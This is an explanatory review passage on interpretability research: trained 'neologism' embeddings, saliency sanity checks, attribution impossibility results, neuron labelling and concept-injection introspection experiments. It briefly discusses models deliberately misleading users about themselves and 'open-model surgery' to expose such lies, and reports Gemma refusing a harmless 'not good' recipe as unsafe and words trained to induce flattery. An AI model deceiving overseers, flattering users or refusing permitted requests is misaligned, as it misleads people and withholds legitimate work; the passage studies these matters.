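2. They write prompts that use the token in a sentence, such as "Give me a ~short answer", where "~short" is the new token. Each prompt comes with a preferred answer, which shows the concept, and a rejected answer, which does not.
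3. They freeze the model and adjust only the new embedding, so that the preferred answers become more likely compared with the rejected ones.

If E is the new embedding, x a prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one, the objective is to

minimise, over E, the average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻).

The error L that Hewitt and colleagues used comes to

L = −ln σ(β(c − r)) − ln σ(βc).

Here c is the natural logarithm of the preferred answer's current probability divided by its probability when training began, and r is the same quantity for the rejected answer. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.2.

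At the start, c and r are both 0 and L is 1.39. If c rises to 5 and r falls to −5, L drops to 0.44. L includes the second term because the first depends only on the gap between c and r. If c fell to −5 and r to −15, the first term would be just as small as before, even though the preferred answer would be about 150 times less likely than at the start. With the second term, L is 1.44, slightly worse than at the start. Hewitt and colleagues added this term after early experiments in which both kinds of answer became less likely and the model's text became incoherent.

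Adding a new word doesn't change how the model processes prompts that don't contain it. This is the main difference from soft prompting, an older technique that trains similar embeddings but attaches them to every input. The user decides when to use a neologism and what sentence to put it in.

If a person chooses the preferred answers, the method uses the word to teach the model a human concept. If a model chooses them, people can use the word to explore what the model prefers.

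### Length, guesses and "good" answers

The position paper includes three small experiments with the language model Gemma 2B. In one, the researchers trained a new word to replace "ensure" in instructions such as "Ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". On the test questions, Gemma never met the length limits with "ensure" but often did with the new word. The longer answers weren't necessarily better. When a prompt with the new word asked for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma met the limit, but its instructions left out what to do with the ladyfingers.

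Another word was meant to make answers more varied. For each training question, a stronger model wrote several answers in turn, each time trying to differ from the earlier ones. The word had to make a later answer more likely than the one before it. The researchers then had Gemma guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the right number within ten tries 69% of the time, since

1 − (8/9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.69.

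Gemma strongly favoured 5 and 7, so even after a hundred tries its chance of success was only about 20%, close to the 2 in 9 it would have if it guessed only those two digits. The new word made success much more likely. The training questions were general, so the effect carried over to a new task. However, the improvement does not require a concept of diversity, because anything that evened out the probabilities of the nine digits would have the same result.

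In the last experiment, the researchers tried to learn from Gemma by training a word for its own sense of "good". Gemma wrote seven answers to each of 50 questions and rated them from 1 to 5. The researchers trained the word using the highest-rated answers as the preferred ones and the lowest-rated as the rejected ones. When they used the word to ask for "extremely good" answers, Gemma rated the results 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely *not* good, Gemma refused, saying it could not provide unsafe recipes. Refusals were often the answers it rated lowest, so this refusal gives some information about how it rates answers. But the difference of 0.6 points is modest, and an ordinary request for a "good" or "bad" answer might have produced a similar one.

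### Seven concepts and five more

A larger study followed in October 2025 and appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven simple concepts in the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They used 2,100 training examples for each word and tested it on 100 new questions. They measured success by how much of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training answers the word closed:

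(score with the word − normal score) / (training score − normal score).

For example, Gemma's answers normally averaged 787 words, and the training answers for "short" averaged 90. With the new word, Gemma's average fell to 54, a drop equal to 105% of the gap between the first two averages.

The table also shows how much of the gap closed when the researchers replaced the new word with Gemma's explanation of its meaning.

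| Concept | New word | Long description | Best of the main synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The words worked very well for everything except long answers. Training with ordinary likelihood instead of preferences closed 70% of the gap on average. Ten examples in Gemma's prompt, without training, closed 46%. The much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 86% from examples alone, so a capable model may not need a trained embedding to learn a new word.

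Five more concepts, such as references to islands, came from the AxBench steering test. The new words averaged 1.79 out of 2, compared with 1.82 when the prompt described the concept in plain English. This is a good result for the method but gives little support to the vocabulary argument, because a short English description worked just as well.

New words should also combine, as ordinary ones do. When Hewitt and colleagues asked for two of the concepts at once, the words closed 52% of the gap, or 76% after training with more varied sentences. They also trained three words together, for "short", "containing more numbers" and "likely". A "likely" answer was one to which Gemini would give a higher probability than it gave Gemma's usual answer. When the researchers asked for a "likely" answer alone, the new word succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% for examples in the prompt. Examples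 did better for "short" (92% against 74%). The overall score for all three concepts together was 0.48 with the new words and 0.39 with examples.

"Likely" is the most interesting of these concepts, because people have no ordinary word for it and would find it hard to judge. The experiment shows that a trained word can control such a property, but not that people can learn anything about the property from the word, since the researchers collected Gemma's descriptions only for the seven simple concepts.

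### Asking the model what its word means

The researchers got these descriptions by asking Gemma about the new words, and they call its answers *self-verbalizations*. Gemma had seen the words only in requests followed by answers that fitted the concept, never with a definition. Yet when asked about the word for wrong answers, it replied that such responses show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt", and in another reply it called them "a digital shrug".

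A model can make up a definition, so the researchers introduced a check called plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in a prompt with the model's description of it and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. For the long descriptions, they asked Gemma twelve questions about each word, and Gemini 2.5 Flash turned the replies into one instruction. These instructions closed 83% of the gap on average.

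Gemma's descriptions may not fully explain this impressive figure. In one reply, Gemma wrongly described the flattering style as "almost robotic, and often overly formal". But many of its replies also called the questioner brilliant and insightful. The instruction Gemini wrote was to begin with a warm compliment, which it could have inferred from this flattery alone. Hewitt and colleagues raise the same possibility for the word "like", which Gemma used constantly in its replies.

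A description can also pass plug-in evaluation by being too broad. The training examples for wrong answers came from a request for factually wrong or otherwise flawed answers. The instruction from Gemma's replies was to answer with, among other things, a random word or a string of characters. This closed 127% of the gap because gibberish is also a wrong answer, but someone reading the instruction would get a poor idea of the training examples. Plug-in evaluation tests whether a description is enough to cause the measured behaviour, not whether it fits only the intended concept.

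In a blog post about the work, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt says nobody yet knows when models can describe what they have learned in this way. Hewitt suggests this ability may be less common for concepts less closely tied to particular words. People would need descriptions of those concepts most.

### Synonyms that only machines understand

Gemma's synonyms for its new words were often strange. In an early experiment, the researchers asked for ten synonyms for the word that produced single-sentence answers. Gemma's response presented the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "lack" as a synonym. Hewitt recalls taking this for a failure. But asking for "a lack answer" to ordinary questions cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 to 4. Gemma's "lack" recipe for tiramisu consisted of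 little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat."

The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that people see as unrelated but that has a similar effect on a model. Another example is "unrivaled", which closed 25% of the gap for flattery. Asking for "a record answer" left the number of sentences unchanged, so not every odd word has this effect. But "lack" may not be machine-only, since a person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that something should be missing and write less. Gemini and Gemma both come from Google, so their agreement is limited evidence about other companies' models.

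Gemma also gave a plausible synonym that failed. It offered "detailed" for the word that produced long answers, but when asked for "a detailed answer", it wrote an average of 733 words, slightly fewer than the usual 778. The best argument for plug-in evaluation is that people judging the synonyms by meaning alone would have wrongly accepted "detailed" and wrongly rejected "lack".

Many of the other odd synonyms can be explained more simply by the words that the embeddings started from. The researchers started four of the seven new words from the embedding of "single", including the one for frequent use of "like". Gemma's synonyms for that word were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone", and none of them made it say "like" much more often. Its synonyms for the flattery word, such as "unique" and "individual", are also close in meaning to "single". The word for single-sentence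 answers started from "accurate", and in one reply Gemma offered an example of an "accurate" answer. A self-verbalization may therefore partly describe an embedding's starting word rather than what the embedding learned in training.

### Comparison with fine-tuning

The usual way to make a lasting change to a model's behaviour is to fine-tune its weights. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (December 2025), Park, Ramamurthi and Terry compared fine-tuning with training new words on Mistral 7B, an open model. They trained one word for answers under 50 words and another, "~kidmode", for answers that suit young children. Each word has 4,096 trainable numbers, while their fine-tuning method, LoRA, trained about 3.4 million extra weights on the same examples.

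| Method | Average length | Suitability for children (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 303 words | 3.0 |
| Plain English instruction | 55 words | 6.9 |
| New word | 53 words | 6.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 346 words (median 76) | 5.7 |
| Both new words together | 82 words | 4.1 |

The new words beat fine-tuning with LoRA, but Park and colleagues used the same training settings for both and did not tune them for LoRA. The fine-tuned model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the maximum length, which explains its high average length and suggests that the settings did not suit it. The comparison with plain English is more informative, because an ordinary instruction worked about as well as the new word for short answers and better for answers aimed at children. The new words also combined poorly, since adding "~short" to "~kidmode" removed most of the effect of "~kidmode".

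When asked to describe "~kidmode", Mistral sometimes invented words such as "poornessily", which it defined as making things easy for everyone to understand. Park and colleagues suggest that the model may have been attempting to write "~kidmode" itself, which had rarely appeared in answers during training. This is a more modest explanation than the model coining a word for its concept.

### Captured or created?

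A trained word may call up a concept the model already had, or it may be a new control that happens to produce the right behaviour. Since the rest of the model is frozen, the word can draw only on abilities the model already has. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) makes a similar point about soft prompting, which can teach a model a new task only if the task is not too different from those in its original training.

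*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) reports that trained embeddings placed before the input can steer even untrained networks very effectively. An untrained network has not learned any concepts, so a new word's success in steering a model can't by itself show that the word picks out a concept the model already had.

Sastre and Rosá trained two new words for Llama 3.1, one on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower and the other on a 35-page article about the "Austral Tower", an invented landmark in Montevideo. With the first word, the model answered questions accurately, wrote good summaries and drew analogies. With the second, it consistently described a famous tower in Uruguay but made up names, dates and heights that contradicted the article. Sastre and Rosá conclude that a word can select a concept the model already has, but conveys only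 the general theme of a new one, without reliable details. They used only ten prompts, but the contrast makes sense, because a single embedding has to get most of its content from what the model learned in training.

Most of the words in the larger Gemma study are probably like the Eiffel Tower example, in that they gave people another way to ask for something Gemma could already produce. For the five AxBench concepts, Gemma itself wrote the training answers from a plain English description, so it could already write about islands on request. "Likely" is different because its standard came from Gemini's probabilities. Nothing suggests that Gemma had a concept of which answers Gemini rates as probable, so this word looks more like a new way to control Gemma's output. The word for Gemma's own sense of "good" comes closest to naming something the model already had, though its effect was one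 of the weaker ones.

Further tests could help distinguish the two possibilities. The experiments mostly test whether a model can *produce* flattery, but a model with the concept should also recognise it. Researchers could show Gemma human-written answers and ask which were "~flattery" answers. They could also train the word several times, starting from "single", "table" and "green", and see whether Gemma described each version the same way. If the versions produced equally flattering answers but Gemma sorted the human-written answers differently with each one, the training would have created several controls for flattery rather than a single concept.

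## How far people can check claims about a model's concepts

People can check a claim about a network only if some result would count against it. Suppose a researcher says that a classifier recognises birds by their shape and supports this with a saliency map that highlights the bird's outline. The map would be worthless as evidence if it looked the same for a network that had learned nothing, and some saliency maps turned out to have this problem. People also did little better than guessing when they used such maps to judge whether an object or a caption mattered more to a classifier.

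### Maps that survive a broken network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests for these maps. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains that learning should change. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it matched over 95% of them, which it could do only by memorising. If a map looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, it shows nothing about how pictures relate to labels.

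Plain gradient maps, which show how much each pixel would affect the score, passed both tests. So did GradCAM, which works from a late layer and highlights broader regions. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values along the way, failed. Its maps barely changed however many layers the researchers randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without a network or training data. People expect a network to use an object's outline, so the maps were convincing.

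With Integrated Gradients, another popular method, the map for a photo of a junco, a small bird, still showed the bird after several blocks of layers had lost their learned weights. But the pattern of which pixels counted for or against the label disappeared almost as soon as the top layers changed. Someone comparing the maps by eye would probably see the bird in both and miss the difference.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of the original test depend on the pictures used. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its maps looked different for a random network. A method that fails the original test may still be informative elsewhere. Passing is also weak evidence for a method, since a map of meaningless noise would pass if the noise depended on the weights.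 The tests are best at exposing bad explanations, including explanations of concepts. Gerasimov and colleagues found that descriptions of features could score well even for a version of GPT-2 with random weights.

### A proof about attribution

Attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributes to the output. People often use these scores to predict what would happen if that part changed, such as whether a higher income would help someone get a loan. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large group of methods, such predictions can be no better than guesses.

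The theorem covers methods with two properties, including Integrated Gradients and the widely used SHAP. The first property is completeness, which means that the attributions for an input x add up to

f(x) − average of f over the baseline,

where f is the model and the baseline is a set of inputs for comparison, such as the training data or a black picture. The second is linearity. If a model simply adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input must get the attribution it would get alone.

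Suppose two models each score applicants on income alone, and an applicant has an income of 1 while the baseline is 0. Model A's score always equals the income. Model B's score rises from 0 to 2 as income rises to 0.5, then falls to 1 at an income of 1 and keeps falling. Both models score 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant, so a complete attribution method must give income an attribution of 1 in both. But earning slightly more would raise the applicant's score under model A and lower it under model B.

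Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the same thing can happen at any input and for any two kinds of behaviour that a user wants to tell apart. Suppose the user wants to know whether the score rises or falls. Let *sensitivity* be the chance of answering "falls" when it falls, and *specificity* the chance of answering "rises" when it rises, each for the least favourable model. Then any rule that uses only the attribution satisfies

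specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which is already as good as the bound allows.

The theorem also requires that the baseline include values outside the small range the user is asking about, and that the set of possible models be rich enough to include functions made of straight pieces, like model B. Neural networks of reasonable size normally meet the second condition.

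The theorem does not apply to linear models, because their behaviour is the same everywhere. It also does not apply to plain gradients if the user asks only about very small changes, or to TCAV, because it uses gradients too, although TCAV has other problems. Users can also skip attribution and run the model many times with altered inputs. If the output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to find out whether a model responds to any of ten pixels in a watermark, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%.

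The theorem concerns the worst-case model, so attribution might still work well on the networks that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten networks for each of eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods such as gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

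### Why a wrong label can look right

The usual way of labelling a neuron or feature encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits a belief and to overlook or explain away the rest. A researcher looks at the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly, thinks of a word that fits them, and reads further examples with that word in mind. If the top pictures show horses, a brown cow further down the list is easy to dismiss as an understandable error. The researcher may never see the many horse pictures that leave the neuron inactive.

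The choice of examples can produce the same false confidence even when no human judgement is involved. Ramaswamy and colleagues used an automatic method to label 123 neurons in a scene-recognition network, once with each of two picture collections. The two labels were very different for 60 of the neurons. One neuron was labelled a "pool table" detector with the first collection and a "horse" detector with the second, and another changed from "washer" to "bicycle". Some of these neurons may respond to several things, but most scored too low on the other collection's label to count as a match. A researcher who used only one collection would have had no reason to doubt its labels.

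A better test fixes the label first and then uses it to predict activations on new inputs. In 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. A language model then received only the description and some text, and had to predict how active the neuron would be at each token. According to Feldhus and Kopf, only about 1,000 neurons, or one in 300, scored at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The low scores are partly due to mistakes by the predicting model, and some neurons may have no short description. The test is also much harder than the one Tigges and colleagues used, which only required telling passages a neuron responds to from random ones.

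### How many concepts a person can follow

Even accurate labels are of little use if an explanation contains too many of them. When Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to mark the concepts in pictures, participants recognised a smaller share of the concepts as the list grew. The median time per picture rose from 17 seconds with 8 concepts to 46 seconds with 32, and the additional concepts did not help participants work out the model's label. When participants could choose the length of an explanation, 82% wanted 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% wanted 64.

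Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend that explanations use fewer than 32 concepts, while the methods they examined use between 112 and 1,197. Their participants were online workers with little knowledge of machine learning, so the limit may be higher for specialists, such as radiologists who already know the signs of a disease. But a short list is easier to check partly because it leaves concepts out, and the model's answer may depend on those concepts.

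### Names written by a language model

Some recent systems have so many concepts that only another model could name them all. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained Steerling-8B, a language model with a built-in list of 33,732 named concepts. To make most of the list, they had a language model attach short tags to passages of text, grouped the nearly 14 million different tags by similarity, and had a language model name each group. They recognised the danger that a model could write a fluent name for a group of tags with nothing meaningful in common, and that another model might then approve it.

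They therefore tested the names on people. For each concept, they listed the words with the highest

lift = frequency in passages with the concept / frequency in all passages.

A word that is a hundred times as common in those passages as elsewhere has a lift of about 100. Nine people saw such lists for 100 concepts. They wrote their own name for each list they saw and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly its words formed a single concept. Of the 303 ratings, 55% were 4 or 5, and 17% were 1 or 2.

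In the second phase, eight people rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 concepts, without knowing where each name came from.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Language model | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |

The wrong names make this a good test because they show that participants did not simply approve any plausible name. The result is encouraging for machine-written names, but 34 concepts are only about a thousandth of the list. Madsen and colleagues do not claim to have validated every name.

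A more serious limitation is that the participants judged names for groups of texts. Madsen and colleagues had prepared these names before they trained Steerling-8B, so the study could not show what the model's own representations contain. The model computes its scores for the next token by adding up contributions from named concepts, a larger number of unnamed ones and a remainder. Anyone can therefore calculate exactly how much "sports" added to a score. But the name may still leave out some of what the representation carries, as with the leaks in concept bottleneck models. Madsen and colleagues' example is a "sports" representation that also carries hidden information about gender.

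The researchers check the model's representations separately, by having a language model judge whether the words associated with a concept match its name. Some of these words are tokens that become more likely when the researchers strengthen the concept. The human study gives some support to the language model's judgments, but its participants did not rate those tokens.

### Inspection, prediction and use

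A person can inspect some examples and judge whether a concept's proposed name fits them. Inspection is quick and may be enough to reject a bad name, but the person must already be able to recognise the concept. It is therefore little help with M−H, the concepts that only machines have. A person could look at every position that supposedly contains one of AlphaZero's new concepts and still not know whether the positions belong together.

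A prediction test doesn't require anyone to know the concept beforehand, because the correct answers come from the model. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim et al.) suggests such a test for chess concepts, in which people predict whether a concept is present in new positions. The same test works for any property that researchers can read from the model, even one as unfamiliar as whether neuron 1383 is active.

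A person can still succeed by learning a shortcut, such as counting the pieces on the board to detect the bishop pair. Researchers can choose new examples where this shortcut fails. But if the concept is unknown, nobody knows which shortcuts to rule out.

If researchers cannot use the machine to check whether the concept is present, they can measure whether people perform a task better after learning it, as the grandmaster study did. People can use a concept successfully without being able to describe it, but then it remains unclear which concept they learned. A developer who corrects a model's mistakes after studying its concepts provides similar evidence. Kim and co-authors accept that a critic could say this measures improvement rather than understanding.

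If people can neither predict a supposed concept nor use it, these tests can't show whether it is too difficult for anyone to learn or an accident of the method. A second network could help to distinguish these cases by learning the concept from examples, as the weaker version of AlphaZero did. People could then check whether the two networks agree on new positions, even without understanding the concept themselves.

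Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true division into parts, which gives them a philosophical reason to prefer prediction and use to inspection. Biologists study the same animal as a system of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to explain, and none of these descriptions is the only correct one. On this view, researchers should judge a set of concepts by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Two different sets could both meet this standard for the same network. Some labels would still be wrong under any division, such as a "horse" label that fails to predict when a neuron is active.

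### Asking the model to explain itself

A person can also question a language model directly. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* mainly proposes making the model an active teacher that works out, over a long conversation, what the user knows and misunderstands, and chooses its explanations accordingly. Its hypothetical example is a language model with AlphaZero's skill that finds out that a player understands sacrifices but not complex positional play. The model could then design puzzles at the right level and answer the player's questions, help that the grandmasters did not have.

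A model that teaches well can still be wrong about itself. The paper states that models do not know why they behave as they do, and compares them to native speakers who form perfect sentences but cannot explain the grammar. A model might also deliberately mislead the user. For this reason, the paper considers other methods better suited to high-stakes uses such as looking for hidden goals.

One proposal for making deception harder is "open-model surgery", in which researchers would strengthen or remove parts of a model's activations while it explains what it is doing, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain operations. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with changes that the researchers control. This could expose some lies, but an honest model with a poor understanding of its own workings would also contradict itself, and a consistent story could still be false.

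Conversations are also hard to evaluate, because the user's replies are part of the method. Two people who start with the same question may have different conversations and learn different things. Critics may also object that a conversation, unlike a list of concepts, leaves nothing for other people to examine. Proponents reply that the model can write a summary at the end. People can share that summary, but it is another account by the model that someone has to check. Plug-in evaluation can do part of this checking by testing whether a model's description of a word has the same effect as the word.

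### Planting a concept and asking about it

To check a model's report about its own state, researchers need to know that state by some other means. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, did this by inserting a known concept into Claude. Lindsey recorded the model's activations for "Tell me about" followed by a word and subtracted the average for other words, which gave a concept vector for each of 50 words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added one of the vectors to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything.

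When a concept was injected at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, detected and correctly named it about 20% of the time. The model had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have worked out the answer by reading its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect one. The vectors also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward yes does not explain the result.

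A positive report is much more informative than a denial. Suppose that researchers inject a concept in half of all trials, and the model reports 20% of the injections and never raises a false alarm. A "yes" then makes an injection certain, while a "no" only lowers its probability from 50% to 44%. In one trial with the vector for "ocean", the model denied detecting anything, but the injection had clearly affected its words, because it added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

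Much of what the model adds to a correct report may be invented. When Opus 4.1 correctly reported an injected vector for text in capital letters, it also described the thought as "overly intense". Lindsey could verify that a vector had been injected and what it represented, but not whether the model had any basis for calling it intense.

Later studies disagree about what such models detect. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with large open models. These often detected that something had happened but could not name the concept, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises the possibility that a model might detect an irregularity without representing it as a fact about its own state. It tests this by comparing injections with equally strange changes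 to the prompt. A model that detects only irregularity should report both, while one that introspects should report only the injections. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) summarises the evidence so far as showing that models cannot reliably tell the two apart.

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a model could detect injected concepts better than its answers suggested. The model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, almost always denied that anyone had injected a concept earlier in the conversation, but its activations contained clear signs of detection, which faded in the last layers. When the researchers first gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. With nine possible concepts, a perfect report would give about 3.2 bits of information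 about which one they had injected. The model's reports gave 1.05 bits, so it could identify the concepts to some extent, but far from reliably.

Smaller models seem to do much worse. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) tested models with 7 and 8 billion parameters by injecting states such as pain and fear. The models named pain in only one of 36 combinations of model, wording and strength, and in 4 of that combination's 120 trials. When asked to report on the same text without the injected state, that model named pain in 3 of 120 trials, so the text alone could explain nearly all of the apparent successes.

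All of these tests depend on the researchers knowing what they injected. Lindsey also tried reversed concept vectors, which have no obvious meaning. At a suitable strength, Opus 4.1 detected them about as often as ordinary ones, and its answers for what they were about included "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania". Lindsey suspects that the model made these answers up, but nobody had a correct answer to compare them with. A concept in M−H would pose the same problem. Researchers could still treat the model's answer as a hypothesis and test whether it predicts which new inputs move the activations in the concept's direction.
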